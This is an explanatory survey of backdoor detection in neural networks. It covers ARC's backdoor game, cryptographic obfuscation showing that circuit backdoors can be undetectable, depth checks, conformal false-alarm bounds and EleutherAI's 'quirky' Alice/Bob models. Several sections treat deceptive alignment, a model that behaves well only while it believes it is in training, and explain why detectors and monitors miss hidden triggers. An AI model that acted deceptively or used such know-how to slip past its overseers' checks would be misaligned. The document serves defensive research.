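The computationally intensive prediction method is only one way to relearn a function. A class of functions is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if some algorithm can learn any function in it from random examples, with any chosen error and failure probability. The algorithm's running time may grow only polynomially as the inputs get longer and the chosen error and failure probability get smaller. Christiano and colleagues prove that every such class is also efficiently defendable, meaning that a polynomial-time strategy can reach any confidence $1-\delta$ once $\varepsilon$ is below one over some polynomial in the input length and $1/\delta$.

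The proof replaces the old prediction method with the efficient learner. To lose at most 1% of the time, the defender sets the learner's error and its failure probability each to a twelfth of that, about 0.08%. Each prediction from a clean sample is then wrong at most 0.17% of the time. By the earlier argument, the learner's mistakes raise the defender's chance of losing by at most three times this figure, or 0.5 percentage points. With 922 votes, contamination adds less than another 0.5 points. The learner needs only a polynomial number of examples, so a polynomially small $\varepsilon$ is enough to keep four samples in five clean.

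The converse is false, since some classes are easy to defend but hard to learn. For general circuits, even defence is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Both results depend on the attacker's freedom to choose any function in the class. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied a weaker attacker, who can influence the model only through its training labels. If training on those labels installs a rule for recognising triggers, the training has learned that rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples could repeat the training and recover it. This attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard to learn.

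Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard. However, Kaneko's defender has labelled examples of triggers, which a defender in the backdoor game doesn't have and which may be difficult to get in practice.

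### The analogy with a model that behaves well only in training

ARC studied the game mainly as an analogy for deceptive alignment. $\mathcal{D}$ is the training distribution, and $f$ is a model that cooperates everywhere. The backdoored function $f^*$ is a model that cooperates only while it seems to be in training, and $x^*$ is an input that reveals that it is not in training. The analogy treats the training process as the adversary, because no attacker produces the deceptive model.

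ARC argues that $\varepsilon$ should be small enough for the theorem to apply in this setting. If the two models disagreed on more than about one training input in $d$, the deceptive model would misbehave often during training, and training would remove the behaviour. ARC assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and treats the VC dimension as similar to the number of parameters. For the ten-layer network above, the VC dimension is roughly a hundred times the number of weights, so misbehaviour could be too rare to show up in training and still too common for the theorem to apply.

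Even with a small enough $\varepsilon$, the defence would probably not carry over to a deceptive model, because such a model's trigger isn't random. The theorem bounds the defender's misses on average over triggers drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, with a new $f^*$ for each one. A deceptive model is a single, fixed $f^*$ that misbehaves on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the distribution. In the running example, that share is one input in a million, while the theorem's bound allows for misses in 2% of cases. The defender could therefore miss every input on which this model misbehaves and still meet the bound. The theorem does rule out a general method of planting backdoors that works for most triggers.

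Relearning has a further weakness against deceptive models. In the game, a freshly trained function is likely to be right about $x^*$ because $x^*$ is a typical input that the attacker singled out only afterwards. A deceptive model picks out its triggers by reasoning about whether it is in training, perhaps from news that is too recent to appear in any training example. The fresh models learn from examples on which the deceptive model cooperated, so they may not reliably predict what a cooperative model would do on such an input. The same kind of training may also make them deceptive, in which case they would agree with the model they are supposed to check.

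ARC worries that other methods of favouring "normal" functions could fail in a similar way, because deceptive reasoning may be more general than the alternatives and so count as more normal. Christiano and colleagues consider neighbourhood averaging somewhat more promising, but they are more hopeful about detectors that examine how the model computes its answer. Such a detector might pick up the step in which the model concludes that it is no longer in training.

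ARC also suggests other restrictions on the attacker. The game could let the attacker choose any trigger that meets some condition requiring a lot of computation to check, limit the attacker's computing power, or require that the original function come from training on a dataset. The defender could also get a record of the attacker's computation, as a stand-in for watching a model train. In an October 2024 talk, Jacob Hilton of ARC suggested that looking at the training data and at the model during training, to see when the backdoor first appears, might help people detect deceptive alignment from a model's internals.

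## Why obfuscation defeats a general guarantee and structure can restore one

Relearning a function gives a fast defence only if the function is easy to learn. A general guarantee would also have to cover functions that are hard to learn. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under two cryptographic assumptions, no such guarantee exists for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which compute their output with AND, OR and NOT gates. ARC considers these circuits essentially as expressive as neural networks. In the backdoor game on these circuits, no polynomial-time detector can do noticeably better than a coin flip, even if the backdoored circuit differs from the original on a single input.

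### Two cryptographic tools

The first assumption is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Cryptographers can use them to build a puncturable pseudorandom function. With a secret key $K$, this function $C_K$ assigns a 0 or a 1 to every input, and nobody without the key can feasibly tell its outputs from coin flips. The owner can also puncture the key at an input $x^*$, which produces a key that gives the right output on every other input, but nobody holding only this punctured key can feasibly predict $C_K(x^*)$ noticeably better than by guessing.

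The second assumption is that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator exists. This is a program that scrambles a circuit without changing what it computes. If two circuits of the same size compute the same function, no polynomial-time observer can tell which one a scrambled version came from. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed such an obfuscator from well-studied hardness assumptions.

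### How the attacker hides the exception

The attacker chooses uniformly random $n$-bit inputs and uses a scrambled version of $C_K$ as the original function $f$. After seeing the trigger $x^*$, the attacker punctures the key at $x^*$ and writes a new circuit that outputs the opposite of $C_K(x^*)$ on $x^*$ and uses the punctured key on every other input. The scrambled version of this circuit is $f^*$, which is valid for $\varepsilon = 2^{-n}$.

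Without the scrambling, the defender could read the exception in the circuit and win. The proof that scrambling hides it goes from the clean pair to the backdoored pair in three steps:

1. Replace the fresh random input $x$ with $x^*$. The original function doesn't depend on the trigger, and both inputs are random, so the pairs $(f, x)$ and $(f, x^*)$ have the same distribution.
2. Replace $f$ with a scrambled circuit that uses the punctured key and stores the correct output for $x^*$. This circuit computes the same function as $f$, so the obfuscator hides the change.
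3. Flip the stored output, which gives $f^*$. The punctured key doesn't reveal the correct output, so the defender can't tell that the stored one is wrong.

A fast detector that could distinguish the first pair from the last would have to detect one of these changes, and so would break one of the two tools.

A defender with unlimited computing power would win easily. For inputs of 100 bits and a class with a VC dimension of a million, the voting defence loses with probability at most about $10^{-23}$. The defender could also try every key until one reproduced the function on ordinary inputs. The circuit contains the evidence of the backdoor, but no fast procedure can extract it.

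### A limit on proof

If the two assumptions hold, nobody can prove that a particular fast detector works on every polynomial-size circuit. A guarantee therefore requires a narrower class of functions, a more restricted attacker or a defender with more information. The theorem doesn't establish how often detectors fail on networks produced by ordinary training. The original function in its proof has outputs that look random, unlike those of a useful classifier, and ARC thinks training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the proof's construction. ARC still takes the result as a warning, because trained networks, most of which remain largely opaque to the people who study them, could be obfuscated in a looser sense.

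The obstacle doesn't arise for the weaker attacker that Kaneko studied, at least when the defender has labelled examples of triggers. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor is inserted by some means other than poisoned labels. In 2024, for example, Draguns and colleagues compiled cryptographic operations directly into a transformer's weights. A downloaded model could contain a similar backdoor.

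Searching for backdoors before any suspicious input arrives is also hard in the worst case. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that it is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete to decide whether a network of simple piecewise-linear units has a small patch of fixed pixel values that forces a chosen label whatever the rest of the image contains. The question has the form "is there a patch that works for every image?", and complexity theorists generally believe the hardest questions of this form are harder than NP-complete problems. A run-time detector receives the trigger and doesn't have to search for it, but the circuit theorem shows that this isn't always enough for detection.

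The circuit theorem may not apply to a defender who knows how the function was built. With the original key $K$, the defender can compute $C_K(x^*)$ and compare it with the circuit's output. This comparison is part of why ARC hopes to catch deceptive models by observing their training, but nobody has shown how to extract anything like a key from a training record.

### Checking the depth of a decision tree

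Narrowing the class of functions, for example to decision trees, can make detection easy. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time, branches left or right, and ends at a leaf that holds the output. The depth of a leaf is the number of different bits tested on the path to it. Christiano and colleagues' defence follows the input to its leaf and rejects the input if the leaf is too deep.

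Suppose that inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, that every tree in the class has at most 1,000 leaves, and that $\varepsilon = 2^{-60}$. A leaf at depth $k$ fixes $k$ bits, so a random input reaches it with probability $2^{-k}$. The trigger reaches one leaf in the original tree and another in the backdoored tree. Any other input that reaches both of these leaves also gets different outputs from the two trees, so such inputs can make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the total. The two paths together fix at most as many bits as the sum of their depths, which gives

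$$2^{-\text{depth}(f,\,x^*)\,-\,\text{depth}(f^*,\,x^*)} \;\le\; \mathbb{P}(x \text{ reaches both leaves}) \;\le\; 2^{-60}.$$

The two depths must therefore sum to at least 60.

The original tree is unlikely to account for much of that depth. It has at most 1,000 leaves at depth 30 or more, and a random input reaches each with probability at most $2^{-30}$, so the chance of reaching any of them is at most $1{,}000/2^{30}$, or about one in a million. The defender rejects at depth 30 or more, so the false alarm rate has the same bound. The defender misses the trigger only if the trigger's leaf in the backdoored tree has depth 29 or less. The trigger's leaf in the original tree must then have depth at least 31, which happens with probability at most $1{,}000/2^{31}$ for a random trigger.

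If the original tree checks only one bit, for instance, the backdoored tree must check at least 59 bits on the trigger's path. A balanced tree with about 1,000 leaves has a depth of only 10, so a path that long stands out.

The bounds get worse quickly as the backdoor is allowed to affect more inputs.

| $\varepsilon$ | Reject at depth | Limit on false alarms | Limit on misses |
|---|---|---|---|
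| $2^{-60}$ | 30 | 0.00009% | 0.00005% |
| $2^{-40}$ | 20 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| $2^{-30}$ | 15 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| $2^{-20}$ | 10 | 98% | 49% |

For trees with $s$ leaves, the depth check requires $\varepsilon$ to be small compared with $1/s^2$. The voting defence tolerates a larger $\varepsilon$, which must be small compared with one over the VC dimension, and for these trees the VC dimension grows roughly in proportion to $s$. But the voting defence needed about 400 million labelled examples in the earlier example, while the depth check needs none and takes about as long as running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues don't know of any proof that polynomial-size trees are efficiently learnable from uniformly random examples.

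The proof relies on the bits being independent. Suppose the first two bits of an input almost always match. Half of all inputs have 1 as their first bit and half have 0 as their second, but hardly any have both. Two shallow leaves can then share almost no inputs, and the inequality above fails. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks exist for other functions that are constant on each of many regions, perhaps even when inputs are not uniform.

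### Read's formula

One might try to extend this idea to Boolean formulas by checking every gate and asking how unusual its inputs are. Thomas Read found an example that defeats this check. Write $ab$ for "$a$ and $b$", and $a \vee b$ for "$a$ or $b$". The original formula is $f = x_n x_{n-1}$, which outputs 1 when the last two bits are both 1. The backdoored formula starts with $g_1 = x_1$, computes

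$$g_k = (g_{k-1} \vee x_n x_k)\,x_k \qquad \text{for } k = 2, \dots, n-1,$$

and outputs $g_{n-1}$.

If $x_n = 1$, each $g_k$ equals $x_k$, so the output is $x_{n-1}$, as in the original. If $x_n = 0$, each $g_k$ equals $x_1 x_2 \cdots x_k$, so the output is 1 only if all the earlier bits are 1. The original always outputs 0 when $x_n = 0$. The two formulas therefore disagree on exactly one input, $n-1$ ones followed by a zero. With $n = 31$, that is about one input in two billion.

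Each step of the backdoored formula uses three gates, and on the trigger all three receive common patterns.

| Gate | Its two inputs on the trigger | Share of random inputs giving the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| $x_n$ AND $x_k$ | 0, 1 | 25% |
| $g_{k-1}$ OR the result | 1, 0 | Over 12.5% |
| That result AND $x_k$ | 1, 1 | Over 25% |

Each of the other patterns at these gates also occurs on at least one in eight random inputs. Each would therefore appear about 125 times or more in a trusted set of 1,000 random inputs, so a detector would flag nothing at any gate when the trigger arrived.

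When $x_n = 1$, the wire carries an ordinary bit, which is 1 half the time. The same wire records whether all the bits so far have been 1 when $x_n = 0$, so a 1 late in the formula is then extremely rare. The cases where $x_n = 1$ hide this rarity by making a 1 on the wire look common. Checking a neural network's activations one unit at a time has the same weakness, because every unit can have a familiar value while the combination is new.

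A detector that considers units together may do better. If Mallen and colleagues' distance score is applied to just $x_n$ and a late $g_k$, the squared distance is about 9 on the trigger and at most about 3 on ordinary inputs. Read's formula is therefore evidence against checking units separately, but it doesn't show how well detectors that use joint activity work.

Rewriting the formula would also expose the backdoor. The backdoored function is logically equivalent to $x_1 x_2 \cdots x_{n-1} \vee x_n x_{n-1}$, whose first term equals 1 on only one in $2^{n-1}$ random inputs. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might rewrite a formula before checking its gates. For general circuits, the obfuscation theorem implies that no fast rewriting procedure can make every backdoor visible to a fast check.

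### Mechanistic defences and deceptive models

Christiano and colleagues call a defence "mechanistic" if, like the depth check, it exploits how the given function computes its value on the given input. Unlike relearning, such a defence doesn't train a second function that could also be deceptive.

The depth check also depends less on a random trigger, because the limit on the sum of the two depths holds for every trigger. If no leaf of the original tree is deeper than 29, every trigger has a depth of at least 31 in the backdoored tree, and the defender makes no errors. An attacker who could choose the trigger would benefit only if the original tree had deep leaves.

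For deceptive models, Christiano and colleagues' hope depends on the model checking whether it is in training when it sees the trigger, but not on most ordinary inputs. But a model could run that check on every input, with only the result changing. The case for mechanistic defences is so far mostly an intuition about how learning-based ones would fail. Christiano and colleagues say that examples are lacking, and nobody has found a quantity that does for a trained network what depth does for a tree.

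### The open question about shallow circuits

Christiano and colleagues ask whether polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable, under reasonable assumptions about which computations are hard. The longest path through such a circuit grows only logarithmically with the input's length. These circuits compute exactly the same functions as polynomial-size formulas, so Read's example belongs to this class.

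Shallow circuits are not efficiently learnable if it is hard to compute cube roots modulo a product of two large secret primes. If shallow circuits were defendable, they would be the first natural class known to allow efficient defence without efficient learning. The existing examples are artificial. In one, each function is a random function with a single exception, and the defender only has to check whether the input is the exception listed in the function's description. If shallow circuits are not defendable, hidden backdoors are already a problem for much simpler functions than general circuits. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published answer to whether shallow circuits are defendable.

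### Repairing the output without finding the backdoor

A defender could also skip detection and try to correct the output. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The idea comes from older work on self-correcting programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To find $37 + 25$, a user picks a random number, say 68, and asks the program for $37 + 68$, which is 5 modulo 100, and $25 - 68$, which is 57. The user then asks it to add 5 and 57, which gives 62. All three answers are right in at least about 55% of attempts, so a majority vote over many random choices is very likely to be correct.

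Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to models whose correct labels are close to a linear function of $n$ numbers. For an input $x^*$, their method draws two random points on a straight line through $x^*$. Each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the possible inputs, so the model is probably accurate on both. The method extends the line through the model's two outputs to predict the label at $x^*$, repeats this several times and takes the median. It needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with $n$, whereas learning a linear function from scratch needs a number of samples at least proportional to $n$. However, the method guarantees an error of at most $\delta$ only if the model's own error on most inputs is below $\delta/(20n)$, which is 2,000 times smaller than $\delta$ when each input has 100 numbers.

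Averaging the model's output over small perturbations of the input is less secure, because an attacker can corrupt the model on the whole neighbourhood of one chosen input without noticeably reducing its overall accuracy. The two random points are usually far from $x^*$, so they usually fall outside that neighbourhood.

A second method produces an entire clean model. It works when the correct labels are close to a function with a few large Fourier coefficients, such as a shallow decision tree. Each coefficient measures how strongly the output depends on a particular combination of input bits. The method queries the suspect model to find the large coefficients, which an attacker can't hide without making the model inaccurate. It then estimates their values from fresh labelled data, so the new model doesn't inherit the backdoor.

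These guarantees rest on assumptions that differ from those of the backdoor game in several ways.

| | Backdoor game | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the input distribution and correct labels | The attacker | Nature |
| Source of the input to check | A random draw | The attacker |
| Defender's access to the model | Full description | Outputs only |
| Correctly labelled data | None | Needed by some methods |
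| Result | Accept or reject | A replacement label or model |

Unlike the depth check, which relies on structure in the function the defender receives, repair relies on structure in the correct labels. The defender can test the suspect model's average accuracy with a modest number of labelled samples, but generally has to assume that the labels have the required structure. Repair also guarantees less than recovery of the original function's exact output, since the repaired label only has to be accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model contained a backdoor.

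Repair makes a planted error harmless in these cases, but it doesn't alert the operator to it. If the building site with the ladder and the crate really is safe, a successful repair would return "safe", and nobody would learn that the network had reached its answer by a different mechanism.

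## Guarantees that can be attached to an existing detector

Nobody can run the backdoor game's voting defence on a large network, and the depth check applies only to decision trees. If a detector runs on real networks but nobody knows how to analyse it, one can still attach a guarantee to it by treating it as a black box that turns inputs into scores.

### Ranking a score among trusted scores

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, start from a trusted set that contains no anomalies. They build the detector on one part of the set and compute anomaly scores for the remaining $n$ inputs. A new input with score $s$ then gets the conformal p-value

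$$p = \frac{1 + (\text{number of held-out trusted scores that are at least } s)}{n+1}.$$

If four of 999 held-out scores are at least as high as the new input's score, then $p = 5/1{,}000$. A normal input's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it lands in the top five with probability 5/1,000. Flagging every input with $p \le 0.01$ therefore gives a false-alarm rate of at most 1% on average, whatever method produces the scores.

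The argument requires the held-out scores and the new normal score to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Inputs used to fit the detector usually aren't exchangeable with new ones, because fitting the detector to them tends to lower their scores. The same problem can arise if the monitored network was trained on the trusted inputs, since its internal activity may differ on examples it has memorised.

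The 1% is an average over both the new input and the choice of held-out inputs, but an operator has only one held-out set. For a target rate $\alpha$ and scores without ties, the actual false-alarm rate varies between held-out sets according to a Beta$(\ell, n+1-\ell)$ distribution, where $\ell$ is $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down. With a target of 1% and 99 held-out inputs, about 22% of operators would have an actual rate above 1.5%. That share falls to about 7% with 999 inputs and almost zero with 9,999. Bates and colleagues also give corrected p-values that are valid at every threshold for at least, say, 90% of held-out sets. In the example, their correction raises $p$ from 0.005 to about 0.010, so a detector that uses it will catch fewer anomalies.

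The p-values from a batch of inputs all depend on the same held-out scores, so combining them also requires care. Fisher's method, a standard test for whether a batch contains any outliers, is supposed to raise a false alarm on 5% of clean batches. When the held-out set is large and the batch is three times its size, the false alarm rate rises to 20.5% unless the operator corrects for the dependence.

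The bound on false alarms does not limit how many anomalies the detector misses. It holds even for a detector that ignores its input and returns a random number, and at the 1% threshold that detector misses 99% of anomalies. A high p-value is evidence that an input is normal only if there is some other reason to think that anomalies get high scores.

### Rare anomalies

A low p-value isn't strong evidence of an anomaly either, if anomalies are rare. Suppose a million inputs include ten anomalies, and a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% catches nine of them. It also flags about 10,000 normal inputs, so only about one in 1,100 flagged inputs is an anomaly. To get about as many real anomalies as false alarms, the operator would need a false-alarm rate of around one in 100,000, and a p-value that small requires at least 99,999 held-out trusted inputs.

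The operator could instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among flagged inputs. Given p-values for $m$ inputs, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that with conformal p-values, the procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below $\alpha$, again on average over held-out sets.

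The procedure still needs trusted data. With 999 held-out scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,000. If $\alpha$ is 10% and there are a million inputs, the procedure can flag inputs with that p-value only if at least 10,000 inputs have it. Only about 1,000 normal inputs will have it by chance, so the procedure almost always flags nothing, which satisfies the guarantee but misses all ten anomalies. To flag only the ten anomalies, it would need at least 999,999 held-out trusted scores, all lower than the anomalies' scores.

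### When deployment data shift

If deployment inputs differ from the trusted ones, exchangeability fails and the actual false-alarm rate can be far from 1%. Suppose 1% of the trusted photographs of building sites show snow, and the detector gives these the highest scores. A threshold that flags 1% of the trusted photographs then flags the snowy ones. In a winter when 30% of new photographs show snow, it flags 30%, even if the network handles all of them as usual. If the inputs instead shift towards low scores, false alarms become rarer than the operator intended, and the detector misses anomalies that a recalibrated threshold would have caught.

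Some shifts can be corrected for, such as covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels doesn't. *ConfHit* (2026), which uses conformal p-values in generative design, mentions extensions to this case. The usual correction weights each held-out example by how common its kind is in deployment relative to the trusted set, so each snowy photograph would count 30 times and each of the others about 0.7 times.

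Weighting restores the bound on false alarms, but it can also keep the detector from flagging real anomalies. If only ten of the 999 held-out photographs show snow, no new snowy photograph can get a p-value below about 3%, so at the 1% threshold the detector would never flag one, even if it set off a backdoor. The defender also has to know the weights, and no weighting helps if the trusted set contains no snowy photographs. Mallen and colleagues' move from easy questions to hard ones is a shift of this kind, so a threshold calibrated on the easy questions would carry no guarantee for the hard ones.

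### What normal examples can teach about anomalies

Bounding misses requires an assumption about the anomalies. Learning theorists have studied which assumptions are enough for a related problem, out-of-distribution detection. In this problem, a learner sees examples from a normal distribution and must then distinguish new normal inputs from inputs from another, unknown distribution. Fang, Li and colleagues (*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, 2022) call the problem learnable if some learner's error approaches the best achievable error as its sample grows, at a rate that holds for every allowed pair of distributions. They extended their results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

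If every pair of distributions is allowed, the problem isn't learnable for any class of classifiers that differ in what they flag, because the two distributions can overlap. If a certain kind of photograph can come from either distribution, a classifier makes the fewest errors by flagging it when anomalies are common and accepting it when they are rare. But a sample of normal photographs contains no information about how common anomalies are. AUROC doesn't depend on how common they are, but Fang and colleagues prove similar impossibility results for it, because the best ranking depends on the anomalous distribution.

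Even without overlap, the problem is unlearnable for classes with a finite VC dimension, under mild conditions, if there are infinitely many possible inputs. A finite VC dimension gave the defender a strategy in the backdoor game, but here all the learner's examples have the same label, "normal". For fully connected networks, learning without overlap is possible only if the number of possible inputs is finite, and then only with a large enough network. This is little help in practice, since there are about $10^{1888}$ possible greyscale images of even 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades.

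Fang and colleagues also show when learning succeeds if inputs are bounded and only finitely many normal distributions are possible. It succeeds exactly when, for each normal distribution, a single classifier can be nearly optimal both on that distribution and on every anomalous distribution that might accompany it.

It also succeeds if some classifier in a suitably limited class makes no errors and an equal mixture of normal and anomalous inputs covers the input space fairly evenly, with density between $1/b$ and $b$ for some constant $b$. Any region without normal inputs must then contain anomalous ones, so the learner can infer where the anomalies are. But the condition excludes anomalies concentrated in a small region. With $b = 10$ and an input space of total size 1, anomalies must cover at least 5% of the space, which is more than an attacker's single trigger pattern would cover.

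Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that a lack of overlap isn't enough to make OOD detection learnable, even if the required sample size can depend on the pair of distributions. This disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. For more favourable cases, they give a general procedure that accepts an input only if it could not be anomalous under any allowed pair of distributions consistent with the trusted sample.

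If every anomaly lies more than a known distance $\tau$ from every normal input, a detector can accept whatever is within $\tau$ of a trusted example and flag the rest. It then misses no anomalies, and false alarms become rarer as trusted examples fill the normal region. If that region has a known maximum size, we can calculate in advance how many examples are enough, but in the worst case this number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Garov and Chaudhuri also get positive results without this separation if the density of the normal or the anomalous distribution is smooth enough.

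They suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have such favourable properties. This explanation seems plausible for benchmarks that contrast handwritten digits with photographs of textures, but it is less reassuring when an attacker chooses the anomalies.

### Verified bounds on an autoencoder's score

Conformal p-values limit the rate of false alarms, but they can't rule out a false alarm on any particular input. Formal verification can rule out false alarms for every one of the infinitely many inputs in a region. *Verification of Unsupervised Neural Networks* (Böing, 2023) applies it to autoencoders, which compress an input through a narrow layer and then approximately reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal data usually reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly, so its reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score.

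Böing computes the worst-case error, the largest reconstruction error anywhere in a chosen region. If the network uses piecewise-linear units, a formula made of linear constraints can express the claim that some input in this region has an error above $\varepsilon$. A solver then either finds such an input or proves that there is none. Repeating this for different values of $\varepsilon$ determines the worst-case error to any chosen accuracy.

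The autoencoders in these experiments had 35 inputs, five hidden units and 35 outputs, and reconstructed short stretches of a noisy sine curve or of heartbeat recordings. In regions around four typical stretches of the sine curve, the worst-case errors were between 0.266 and 0.422, each accurate to within 0.025. Random sampling in the same regions found no error above 0.255. An operator who relied on sampling might have set the threshold at 0.3, which still allows false alarms. A threshold of 0.45 provably rules them out in all four regions.

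The same method can find the smallest error in a region. If this error is above the threshold, the autoencoder flags every input there. Verification can therefore rule out missed anomalies, but only in regions that someone has already identified as anomalous. Böing warns against confusing a description of the autoencoder with a description of where anomalies lie.

Verification is practical only for small networks, because the solver's running time can grow exponentially with the number of units. The general-purpose solver in these experiments was too slow for standard image benchmarks such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In *Post-Robustifying Deep Anomaly Detection Ensembles by Model Selection*, Böing, Klüttermann and Müller handled MNIST by replacing one large detector with 1,000 small networks, each taking only 32 pixels as input. Each network learns to output roughly the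 same constant on normal images, and the anomaly score is the root mean square of the networks' deviations from that constant.

They certify that a given normal image will still score below the threshold after any change that alters no pixel by more than a set amount. They find the largest possible deviation of each small network separately and combine these into an upper limit on the ensemble's score. The true maximum may be lower, since different networks may reach their largest deviations on different images, but the gap was under 2% in 20 test cases.

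For one digit, the limit was initially above the threshold. Böing and colleagues removed the networks with the largest deviations until the limit fell below the threshold, which left 856 of the 1,000 networks and hardly changed the AUROC. On eight other datasets with 10 to 561 features, verifying an ensemble of this kind took about the same time, while verifying an ensemble of autoencoders timed out on the largest dataset.

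The certificate rules out false alarms near one normal input, but not missed anomalies. A detector that gave every input the same low score would satisfy it. Removing the networks most sensitive to small changes might even help an attacker whose trigger is a small change, and an AUROC measured on ordinary anomalies wouldn't show this.

*Provable Guarantees for Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection through Logical Constraints* (Katzke, Lutz et al., 2024) proposes building rules into a detector so that its outputs satisfy them by construction. The example is a detector of odd responses in a survey about benefits for job-seekers. One rule would be that most people are expected to accept a recommendation to support a strong candidate. Such rules can express only what the designers already know about normal behaviour, and the paper reports no results.

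### From scores to mechanisms

None of these guarantees refers to mechanisms. For conformal p-values, an input is normal if it is drawn from the trusted distribution, and in the backdoor game the trigger is drawn from that distribution too. If a detector's score depends only on the input, the trigger's score is exchangeable with the trusted scores. The bound on false alarms then applies to triggers as well, so at a 1% threshold the detector misses at least 99% of them on average.

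A score based on the network's internal activity can do better, because the attacker has adapted the network to the trigger. The conformal procedure works for such scores without change, and one could apply it to those that Johnston and colleagues compute from language model activations. A solver could in principle also bound an activation-based score over a region of inputs, but it would have to encode the monitored network along with the detector.

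Some recent work combines conformal methods with internal activations for other purposes. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) trains small classifiers, called probes, on a language model's internal states as it reads a prompt. The probes predict properties of the answer before the model starts writing it, and conformal calibration lets them abstain unless a prediction reaches a chosen level of confidence. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) also bases conformal prediction for language models on internal representations. Such probes need calibration examples labelled with the property they predict. A defender looking for unknown anomalies has no such labels, so only the bound on false alarms is available.

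In the building-site network, the score could be the activity of feature B. None of 999 held-out photographs activates B, so the photograph with the ladder and the crate gets a p-value of 1/1,000. The ranking shows that this level of activity is rare, but a defender needs knowledge of the network to show that B is a separate route to "safe", and might choose the wrong score without it. For example, ranking the wires of Read's formula one at a time would produce only unremarkable p-values.

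For decision trees, the depth check bounds both false alarms and misses, as long as the input bits are independent. If they aren't, a defender could still bound false alarms by ranking the depth of a new input's leaf among the depths for trusted inputs, but would lose the bound on misses.

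## Detectors tested on language models with known faults

A conformal threshold can be set with normal inputs alone, but measuring how many anomalies a detector misses requires examples of them. In 2023, EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, created such examples by training language models, which it called "quirky", to answer some prompts correctly and others by a faulty rule.

### Alice and Bob

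*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* introduces twelve tasks, each made up of questions with two possible answers. Every prompt names a character. Training teaches the model to answer correctly when the character is Alice and to give the answer produced by a fixed rule when the character is Bob.

| Task | Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Is this city the capital of this region? | Is it the region's most populous city? |
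| Hemisphere | Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Is its longitude greater than zero? |
| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? |
| Authors | Did this person write this book? | Is the author's first name right? |
| SciQ | Is this the answer to a science question? | Does the answer appear in the accompanying text? |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive or negative? | Does it contain any of 2,000 positive words? |
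| NLI (natural language inference) | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Does the second contain a word such as "not" or "never"? |
| Five arithmetic tasks | Is this result correct? | Is it the true result with its first digit raised by one? |

Every answer the model gives as Bob counts as an anomaly, even if it is correct, as Bob's answers often are. For example, Tokyo lies north of the equator and has a positive longitude, so Alice and Bob both place it in the northern hemisphere. They disagree about New York, which has a negative longitude. In the addition task, Alice accepts $23 + 45 = 68$ and Bob accepts $23 + 45 = 78$.

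The researchers trained eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each task separately, which gave 96 quirky models. They also ranked the questions by difficulty. Questions about small cities count as harder than questions about large ones, for example, and most arithmetic questions get harder as the smaller of the two numbers grows. The trusted set contains only Alice's questions from the easiest quarter. The detector has to distinguish Bob's questions from Alice's within the hardest quarter.

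The 2023 detector worked in four steps:

1. For each layer of the model, train a probe (a simple classifier) on Alice's easy questions to predict her answer from the layer's internal activity.
2. For any question, record the output of every probe, which gives a list with one number per layer.
3. Fit a Gaussian, or multidimensional bell curve, to the lists from the trusted questions.
4. Score a new question by the Mahalanobis distance of its list from the centre of that Gaussian.

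The best kind of probe had an average AUROC of 0.94 over eleven tasks. Its AUROC was at least 0.997 on the five arithmetic tasks, but only 0.82 on the authors task and 0.78 on SciQ. A later version of the paper gives an average of 0.95. Both averages exclude the population task, whose easy questions all had the same correct answer.

### Mahalanobis distance in two dimensions

Suppose a detector uses two internal features. On the trusted questions, the first has an average of 2 and the second an average of 3. Both have a variance of 1, and they tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. Fitting a Gaussian means calculating these numbers, which form a mean and a covariance matrix:

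$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Mahalanobis distance of a new input $x$ is

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}.$$

If the two features differ from their averages by $a$ and $b$, this works out as $d^2 = (a^2 + b^2 - 1.6ab)/0.36$.

| Input | Difference from average | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance |
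|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5) | +2, +2 | 2.83 | 2.11 |
| (3, 2) | +1, −1 | 1.41 | 3.16 |

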